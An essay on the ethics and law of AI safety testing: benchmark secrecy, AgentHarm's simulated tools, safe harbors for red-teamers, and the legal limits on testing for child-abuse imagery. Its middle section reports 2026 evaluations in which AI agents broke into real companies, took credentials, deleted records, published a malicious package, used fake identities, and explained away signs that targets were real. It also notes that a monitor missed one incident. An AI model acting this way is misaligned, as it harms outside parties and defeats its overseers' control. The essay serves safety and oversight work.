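Researchers can usually publish total scores safely, but not a list of the topics on which a named model gave dangerous help. Even without the answers, an attacker could use that list to decide where to start. If a test produces something alarming, the researcher should stop and contact the developer privately rather than post the result for others to check. Some companies pay for such reports.

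Almost no one in this position can run laboratory trials, nor should they be able to. An independent researcher could hire a commercial ethics board, but its approval would not replace review by a biosafety committee or by specialists who can judge what is safe to publish.

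## Agent tests with simulated tools, and tests that reached real systems

An AI agent can do harm directly by sending messages, running programs or making payments, whereas a dangerous answer about virology does no harm until someone uses it. Anyone who tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task therefore has to decide what its actions will connect to. AgentHarm, a test set from 2024, used simulated tools. In a series of hacking tests in 2026, agents had internet access by mistake and broke into real companies' systems.

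### AgentHarm's imitation tools

Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute built *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). It contains 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four versions, with fuller or looser instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, making 440 in all. Each task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps testers distinguish an agent that refused from one that couldn't do the job.

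The researchers wrote every task by hand, and a second person reviewed each one. They had tried generating tasks with language models, but the results were poor and unrealistic. They chose openly malicious tasks, guided by the terms of use of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and avoided dual-use ones.

The agent gets tools for searching the web, sending email or running commands, with names like those of real services. Each is a short program that returns prepared text and changes nothing outside the test. An agent that "sends" an email receives a confirmation, but no email is sent. This makes the set safe and cheap to run. In September 2024, running GPT-4o on the public test tasks cost $1 to $4.

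The imitation tools also limit misuse, because an agent trained on AgentHarm would mostly learn to operate tools that don't exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues decided against real-world interaction partly because someone could use the tasks to build a more effective harmful agent.

The disadvantage is that the tasks are easier and less realistic than real crimes. A high score shows that an agent is willing to try and has basic competence, but not that it could defraud anyone. This disadvantage seems worth accepting in a test of refusals. The set still revealed a weakness that chat tests can miss. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of requests asked as ordinary chat questions, but only 50.0% of similar tasks that involved tools.

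### Why test makers hold items back

SecureBio withheld its virology questions partly because the answers could help an attacker. AgentHarm withheld 30% of its tasks because developers might train models on them.

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which can easily include a public test set. A model trained on the test items may refuse them because they are familiar, while still helping with similar requests that were not in its training data. It then looks safer than it is, even if no one meant to cheat.

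AgentHarm has 44 tasks for adjusting a test's settings, 264 for public testing and 132 that stay private. Andriushchenko and colleagues took two precautions against training on them:

- The public files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for in their training data. If they find it, they can remove the file around it.
- The researchers ran the private tasks only on their own copies of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which did not pass the tasks on to the models' developers. Sending the tasks through a company's ordinary service would have shown them to that company.

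The canary string works only if developers look for it and act on what they find. It can also be lost when someone copies the tasks into another data set, as test makers often do. Private tasks give stronger protection. They also help detect the problem, because a later model that refuses the public tasks much more often than the private ones may have trained on the public ones.

That check is fairly rough. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o's harm score (which gives partial credit for completed steps) was 48.4% on the public tasks and 45.3% on the private ones. With a jailbreak, the scores were 72.7% and 63.1%. Training on the set can't explain this gap of almost ten points, because the set was new. The private part contains only 33 distinct tasks in four versions each, and those tasks may have been harder.

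Testers may keep items secret to prevent misuse or to prevent a developer from training a model on them. To prevent misuse, they have to keep an item from attackers but can usually show it to the developer. To prevent training, they have to keep even harmless questions out of the developer's data, but they could show them to an outside scientist and can publish them once the test is retired.

By late 2026 Gray Swan was keeping more of its test material private than it had with AgentHarm. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks, with reports on 78 models, but keeps the benchmark items private. Gray Swan says this is to keep them out of training data, though the risk of misuse would be enough reason to withhold the two benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan also collects new attacks through public competitions, so it doesn't have to rely on one fixed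 list.

Readers of the tracker can compare scores but can't judge the quality of the test items, whereas they can inspect 70% of AgentHarm's tasks. AgentHarm's split seems better to me for refusal tests that don't require storing dangerous answers, because outsiders can examine the public tasks and the private ones still guard against models being trained on the test.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

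AgentHarm can use simulated tools because it mainly tests whether a model is willing to carry out harmful tasks. A test of hacking ability usually needs real software for the model to attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of information, the "flag", on a machine in a test network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. People outside the test network are safe only if the network is sealed or the model stays within its limits.

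On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its September assessment adds a fourth incident, which the search had missed.

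Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all the exercises, and Anthropic used them in its regular testing before release. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, which was false. They did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Four models reached real systems:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task.
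- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one in the exercise. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that it deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's database.
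- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Google's case was similar. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during an exercise run by Irregular. Again, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and the model had internet access by mistake. It reportedly stopped when it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information from them.

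Much less is known about Meta's case. Its model, Muse Spark, exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

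METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

### How the internet came to be available

Anthropic, Google and Meta all trace their incidents to exercises from the same supplier, Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It is less clear what kind of mistake this was.

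In its July report, Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically used the internet. Another source told CNN (2026) that some of Meta's test environments deliberately have limited internet access to imitate real threats, but that something had gone wrong in the setup.

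These accounts suggest that the two sides may have understood "sealed" differently. If so, someone at Irregular could have checked a machine, found it working as expected and approved it. This inference rests partly on anonymous sources. Irregular told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not supposed to be able to get online, which fits a simple technical error better.

The models' own behaviour was also part of the problem. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and took reckless risks to finish the task.

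The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic admits that simulations may not predict what a model would do to a real company.

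Even the research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to detect that a test has gone wrong.

### What a review could have caught

These exercises had no human subjects, so they would probably not have gone to an ethics board. Even if they had, protecting the owners of outside systems requires someone who understands networks. Happe and Cito found that most papers on agents that hack report precautions such as isolated networks, but these protect outsiders during a test only if someone makes sure they work.

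The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run. This would almost certainly have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, and probably in Google's and Meta's. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet as one measure that could have prevented the incidents.

Isolation would not have been enough in every case. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw the testers did not know about. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access, with the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts by Mythos 5 to influence real software maintainers using fabricated identities. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. No agent had escaped, because they already had internet access. The issue was whether they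 stayed within the limits of the task.

A second person could have checked the test plan for mistakes that no network scan would find. Looking up the invented company names would have shown that real companies were using them. Someone at Anthropic who compared its instructions with Irregular's specification might have noticed that they conflicted about internet access. This check only works if the reviewer comes from the other organisation, or at least did not build the exercise.

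The reviewer should also ask whether the model can complete the task and what happens if it can't. In several of the incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and then looked elsewhere. The early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. Any exercise could easily include a working way for the model to give up.

Stop conditions would have limited the damage. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person or a program to intervene. A rule that ended a run at the first connection to an outside address would not require anyone to judge what the model intended. This matters because one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It relied on the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. In tests, monitors that block actions during a run reliably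 caught the same kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes most of these checks in the practices it now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that it can in principle complete the exercise.
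- Instructions should state which targets and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has none.
- A live monitor should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside those limits.

These practices would very likely have prevented the incidents or made them much shorter. But they do not require someone other than the builder to verify the isolation, and they include no plan for contacting outsiders if a test harms them. Although testers can't know whom a runaway agent will reach, they can decide in advance who will send the warning, how soon, what records to keep for the victim, and whom to ask when a company doesn't reply.

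People disagree about how often tests should have internet access. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports Irregular's view that models need it for a full test of their hacking skills. That may be right for some skills, and Anthropic also allows exceptions. But the tester and the developer benefit from the added realism, while strangers bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. A team should have to show why a copy of the relevant websites on a closed network would not be enough.

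University groups and independent researchers can avoid most of this risk with few resources. They can use simulated tools to test whether an agent refuses. If they need real software, they can block every outside connection except the one to the model. They should not give a hacking agent internet access unless someone is available to watch and stop the test.

### When the owners and the public found out

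| | Incident | Developer learned | Owners told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September | September |
| Google | May | Late July, by Irregular's account | Date unclear | 18 September |
| Meta | Date unclear | Probably late July | Date unclear | 5 August |

The longest delays came before anyone noticed the incidents. At least one of Anthropic's first three incidents went undetected for about three months, and the fourth for about seven months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. An owner who doesn't know about a break-in can't change stolen passwords or restore deleted records, so the months before discovery probably mattered more than the few days between discovery and notification.

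Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking. It stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the search, identified the three incidents the next day, a Friday, and notified the organisations it could reach on Monday. It told the public three days later, while still trying to reach the third organisation. In September it reported having notified all affected parties, but it is unclear whether those include the owners of all 15 systems that ran the malicious package.

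Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". The incidents were four months old by then, but Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July, which would mean Google was silent for about seven weeks. Google says it contacted the affected organisations. If it did so promptly, those most in need of a warning had one, and the delay in public disclosure mainly affected others.

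Other testers are part of "everyone else", and they had reason to want the information sooner. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified other companies at about the same time, possibly as a result, though the published accounts do not establish the connection. If OpenAI had said nothing, the connections might have stayed open much longer.

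Reporting quickly did reduce accuracy. Anthropic did not mention the deleted records in its July report, and it later regretted its strong claims about what Claude had believed. It corrected both points within about six weeks, after a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. It also signed an agreement giving METR broad access for an independent investigation. An early report followed by corrections was more useful than a long silence would have been. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

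Probably no federal rule written for AI tests required these disclosures. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for "establishing" federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, which implies that they did not yet exist. Reporting rules in California, New York or the EU may still have applied, as may ordinary data breach laws. Anthropic's July report does not cite a legal duty to publish.

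The differences in timing suggest that the companies were not working to a common deadline. Coordinated disclosure does not set one, because it covers flaws rather than harm caused by testers. Here the companies owed a warning to people who had never heard of the test. A sensible minimum would be to tell affected owners as soon as the tester can identify them, without waiting for a full investigation, and to tell other users of the same test environment at the same time.

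## Tests for child sexual abuse material, which the law restricts

Testing whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material can break the law, because a test that gets past the safeguards creates an illegal image on the team's own computer. A sealed network protects outsiders from a hacking agent, and testers can lock away a model's answer about dangerous biology, but containment doesn't solve this problem because possessing the image is itself a crime. A good reason for making it may be no defence. Neither an ethics board's approval nor permission under the developer's terms of use can authorise an offence.

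### US federal law has no general exception for testing

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, receive or possess child sexual abuse images, which the statutes call child pornography. The definition covers photographs of real abuse, computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from such photographs, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Another statute prohibits making or possessing obscene images of child abuse, including drawings, even if the child does not exist.

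None of these laws has a general exception for research or safety testing. Someone charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. This might help a person who came across an image by accident. A red team running hundreds of requests could quickly exceed the limit, and it would struggle to claim that it got the images by accident, because it was trying to make the model fail.

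Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the Constitution limits some prosecutions. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban realistic images made without any real child unless they were obscene. This ruling gives testers little assurance, because they can't know in advance whether an output will resemble a real child. The model may also have been trained on photographs of real abuse. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that many generated images come from open-source models trained on such photographs.

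Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, who argued in the *New York Times* that the law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers or properly distinguish them from malicious users. She thinks this scares companies away from rigorous testing. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a careful company, but its lawyers would be reluctant to approve a test on that assumption.

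Stanford research recommends that Congress create a safe harbor for companies that red-team their models for child sexual abuse material. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn compares these companies to security researchers, whom the Justice Department agreed to protect in 2022. That policy tells federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, so it doesn't cover illegal images. A similar policy for AI testing would be quicker to adopt than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not bind state prosecutors.

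In January 2026 the safe harbor was still a proposal. Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* summarises the *New York Times* article as a call for immediate congressional hearings to work out the safe harbor's scope.

### The UK's authorisation scheme

The British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill on 12 November 2025 to address the legal restrictions on such tests. The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for child abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister taking the bill through the House of Lords, wrote that the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming.

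The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create defences for authorised people who test technology. It specifies the purpose of the tests and the offences involved, and leaves most other details to ministers.

| | Set by the Act | Left to ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Only people the Secretary of State authorises | Whom to authorise |
| Purpose | Finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it | How to run the tests |
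| Offences covered | A list for each part of the UK | Changes to the list, with Parliament's approval |
| Conditions | None | Conditions, fees, suspension and withdrawal |
| Breach of conditions | Any new offence can carry only a fine | Whether to create such an offence |

Parliament does not vote on individual testers. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) compares choosing them to a contractual or regulatory process, and argues that ministers need to act promptly as testers and technology change. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Ministers could also authorise government staff.

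The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations" to run these tests, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. AISI is to help the Home Office design the conditions for testing after consulting industry, child-safety groups, police and academics. The conditions are meant to prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing.

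Legal risk can begin early in a test. In England and Wales, the listed offences include requesting a fake intimate image of an adult, so a tester who names a real person without consent might commit an offence even if the model refuses. They also include possessing written guidance on abusing children, which a chatbot could produce without any image.

In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson said the bill would make it a crime to possess guidance on using AI to create child abuse images. A published list of wordings that got past a model's safeguards could arguably count as such guidance. The university groups' practice of releasing successful attacks could then be a crime as well as a danger to the public.

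### The power is in force, but testing needs more

The bill became law in late April 2026, and the power to create the testing defence came into force on 29 June, but that power doesn't protect anyone by itself. Ministers must first make regulations, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft. Ministers must then authorise particular testers. They do not seem to have taken either step by late August 2026, though they may have done so by early December.

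The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in late August either. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences, as does anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety researcher might try to use this last defence, but would have to prove it after being charged, whereas authorisation would tell a tester whether the work was permitted before it began.

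The delay has limited what the IWF can investigate. In May 2026, six months after the announcement, IWF (2026) told the government that its analysts had found chatbot pages displaying images of known victims. The charity, which ministers had named as a likely tester, could not test whether the chatbots themselves generated such images because this was beyond its "current legal remit".

### The EU ban and national criminal law

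An EU ban on "nudification" apps, AI tools that undress people in photographs, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is part of the AI Act, which generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. The ban therefore probably allows testing of an unreleased model, but it is less clear whether it allows testing of a released one. In both cases, each member state's criminal law still applies to the images, and an exception in the AI Act would not make it legal to possess them.

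Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk. One co-author works at Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime. A university group that releases an image model for others to study should therefore get legal advice, even if it never prompts the model for illegal material.

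### Checks that avoid making the material

AISI reports that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". In general terms, a developer can look at what goes into a model, what its filters block and how it handles legal material:

- **Training data.** Software can compare training images with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images, so staff don't have to look at them. It will miss images that nobody has yet identified.
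- **Filters.** Testers can disconnect the image generator and record only whether a filter blocks a written request. This doesn't reveal what the model would do with a request that got through.
- **Neighbouring legal content.** Testers can check whether a model will make sexual images of fictional adults. A model that refuses is probably safer, but one that complies may still block illegal requests, and this check can't show whether it does.
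- **Use after release.** A company can monitor attempts at misuse and act on reports. By then, someone may already have made and shared an image.

In the third check, as with the WMDP benchmark, the tester infers dangerous behaviour from something safer to observe. These checks can find many faults, and developers have little excuse for skipping them. But they can't show how often the complete system would produce illegal material for a determined user, and they may miss a failure that appears only when all the system's parts work together.

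AISI and Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, published a protocol on 17 December 2025 for developers and for the platforms that host models. According to Thorn (2025), it covers the whole life of a system, from training to moderation. AISI says the protocol lists reliable detection in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem. This also limits direct testing, because a person has to look at some of the outputs if software can't grade them reliably.

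Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* points out that a higher count of harmful outputs may mean only that a company tested or detected more. The Tech Coalition is an industry group whose members benefit from this argument, but the argument is correct. A published ranking by raw counts would reward companies that looked less hard. Comparing rates of harmful outputs under shared test conditions would be fairer, and would not require anyone to release the requests or the images.

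### The case for authorised testing

The main argument for authorising these tests is that models reach the public anyway, and malicious users will then run the test without any safeguards. On 28 December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated and shared an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes an apology from the Grok account that estimates their ages at 12 to 16 and blames a failure in safeguards. A legal test might not have prevented this, but such testing should find this kind of failure in products that ordinary people use.

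IWF figures show that the wider problem is serious, but they are weaker evidence for this remedy. Confirmed reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page, however, and the number of images and videos fell by about 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The figures don't show how many of these images came from mainstream products that a developer could have fixed before release.

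AISI expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, particularly those they can download and run on their own machines. A developer could test such a model thoroughly and still be unable to stop someone from retraining it. Testing before release is most useful for services that the developer continues to control.

The law also permits testing without requiring it. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the UK power but calls for mandatory assessment before a model goes on the market. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could lead to such a requirement, because it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless they have already put forward draft regulations. If companies become responsible for assessing this risk, they will have a much stronger claim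 to a lawful way of measuring it.

### Objections to the exemption

Someone could use an exemption as cover for making or collecting the material. The UK scheme reduces this danger by requiring authorisation in advance, whereas a general research defence would let people claim a good purpose after the police found the files. An authorised organisation could still employ a dishonest person or suffer a leak. The Home Office memorandum recognises that a tester might fail to meet the safety conditions, and leaves open a criminal penalty. A fine alone seems light for a serious breach, so the regulations should state that a tester who goes outside the authorisation loses the defence to the underlying offences.

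Authorisation can't remove the harm to victims. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) reject the idea that synthetic material is fundamentally less harmful because it has no direct victim, arguing that this view overlooks a range of risks. A test image might resemble a real child or derive from photographs of past abuse, and the people in those photographs have not agreed to help improve a product. Supporters of testing can reply that a few images made under strict control may prevent many more from circulating. I find that persuasive only if testers use the indirect checks first, never use a real child's likeness, stop once they have confirmed the failure, and destroy the output as soon as the law allows.

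Independent researchers have a different complaint, that they would probably be excluded. The Act would allow ministers to authorise a university or even an individual, but fees, security conditions and the intention to choose only a few organisations make that unlikely. The US proposal also focuses on technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press. As a result, developers would do much of the testing of their own models, and outsiders could not repeat it.

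Restricting access seems right to me, because this kind of work can't safely be open to everyone. The drawbacks would be smaller if at least one authorised tester were independent of the developers, accepted suggestions from outside researchers about what to test, and published overall results. Academics are already due to be consulted on the safeguards and could ask for these arrangements.

Independent researchers should not attempt direct tests until a scheme covers them, however good their reasons. If an unrelated test produces such an image, they should stop and get legal advice at once. They should not attach the image to a report to the developer, as they might with evidence of an ordinary flaw, because sending it could be a further offence. They can report online material to the IWF in the UK and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

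## Permission to test commercial models

Most harmful requests are legal to send, unlike requests for child abuse images, but sending them to a commercial chatbot usually breaks the developer's terms of service. Users accept these terms when they open an account. The terms normally include a usage policy that lists prohibited requests and activities, and a good adversarial test set covers much of that list. An ethics board can approve the research, but it can't waive the tester's contract with the developer.

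The policies allow some testing. Anthropic's policy has prohibited jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. The policy OpenAI published in January 2024 let people bypass its safeguards if the company supported the work, for example as red teaming. In both cases, the company decides who may run a test that its own product might fail.

### What a tester risks

The most likely penalty is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended people doing research in the public interest. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers. In the one case it describes, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or explanation. The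 artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also blocked the artist's credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account.

A suspension can also interrupt work unrelated to the test. A doctoral student who uses the same account for other experiments may be unable to continue them, and a small lab may depend on one company's models for most of its projects.

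A lawsuit is less likely but would cost far more. Besides suing for breach of contract, a company could try two American statutes:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court read this law narrowly in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, so a claim against a paying customer who merely typed a forbidden request would be doubtful. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position.
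- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows claims against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a jailbreak does that.

Longpre and colleagues point out that companies have used both laws against security researchers. They also cite the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which the company alleged in its defence that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument in a commercial dispute, not against a safety researcher, but it would probably worry a researcher's lawyer.

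These risks affect what people study. Longpre et al. found in informal discussions with colleagues that some researchers chose milder attacks, or text rather than images, because they were unsure how a company would react. Others showed their findings only to close contacts. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which testers can download and run without an account that a company could close. Everyone in these discussions had gone ahead with safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely.

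### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several of these companies ran bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults, and some promised not to sue researchers who followed the rules. But these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. They did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech or dangerous instructions, which is what an adversarial test set is built to do.

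The companies also explained little about how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The paper proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under the **legal safe harbor**, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It would treat the work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive the conflicting parts of its own terms for that research only. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

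Under the **technical safe harbor**, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal when it suspends someone and restore accounts it had penalised by mistake. It would also run an access program with independent review of proposals, and would not limit research merely because the results might be against its interests.

Researchers would have duties in return. They would test only the systems the rules allow, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and stop at once if they came across other people's private data. They would report flaws promptly and wait, usually 90 days, before making them public.

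Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can check afterwards, so a person who used a model's answer to hurt someone would have no protection. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions, because a company watching a conversation about explosives has to decide within minutes or hours, when a careful tester and a real attacker may look the same.

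The legal safe harbor is also limited, because a company can give up its own claims but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers helps somewhat. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice, for instance, may not involve looking for a security flaw.

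### Who should judge good faith

Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company is not the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company has a conflict of interest when a researcher's findings embarrass it. If the company and the researcher disagreed about a lawsuit, a court would decide whether the researcher had followed the rules.

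They suggest two arrangements for researchers' accounts. A trusted outside body, such as a university or a nonprofit, could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own keys to the company's service. It would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Companies unwilling to let an outside body approve researchers could instead run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

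Advance approval is better for researchers than appeals because it assures them before they start that their accounts are safe. But a university that is responsible for misuse has a strong reason to approve its own staff and turn away outsiders. Longpre and colleagues would include nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons in the network, which might help people without a university post. Anyone with an account can appeal, but the model under test may have changed by the time an appeal succeeds.

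Courts are independent, but a researcher who has to defend a lawsuit to prove good faith has already suffered much of the harm a safe harbor should prevent. A small standing panel with members from outside the industry could settle most disputes more cheaply.

### What came of the proposal

Before publication, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The limits of both terms were ambiguous, and "academic" could exclude people working alone.

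Three of the researchers, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), then argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's later policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers.

In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a request from researchers for an exemption from section 1201 of copyright law to study bias and other failings in generative AI. The office recommended against it that October, and the Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation. The office's main reason was that the obstacles researchers described, such as losing an account, came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. This suggests that ordinary testing may not break section 1201, but the decision gave researchers no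 protection. Even an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, came closer to the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The code is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to the most capable models. The promise is part of a commitment by each company to give access to evaluators who meet its published criteria, so it might not protect someone with an ordinary subscription.

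In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance expressly covers safety bypasses. It lists the memo by Klyman and colleagues and a 2025 proposal on flaw reporting among the recommendations it follows.

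HackerOne also adopted the principle that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it does not let organisations remove protection retroactively. If the organisation and the researcher can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. This is fairer than letting the organisation decide alone, but HackerOne names no arbiter to make a ruling.

The safe harbor covers only systems owned or controlled by an organisation that has opted in. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbor. The announced commitments cover much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but little of the technical half. They don't include keeping or restoring researchers' accounts, although researchers are more likely to face suspension than legal action.

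Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe-harbor terms, reviewed ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that the bills regulate large developers, create no new offences for researchers, and contain no safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

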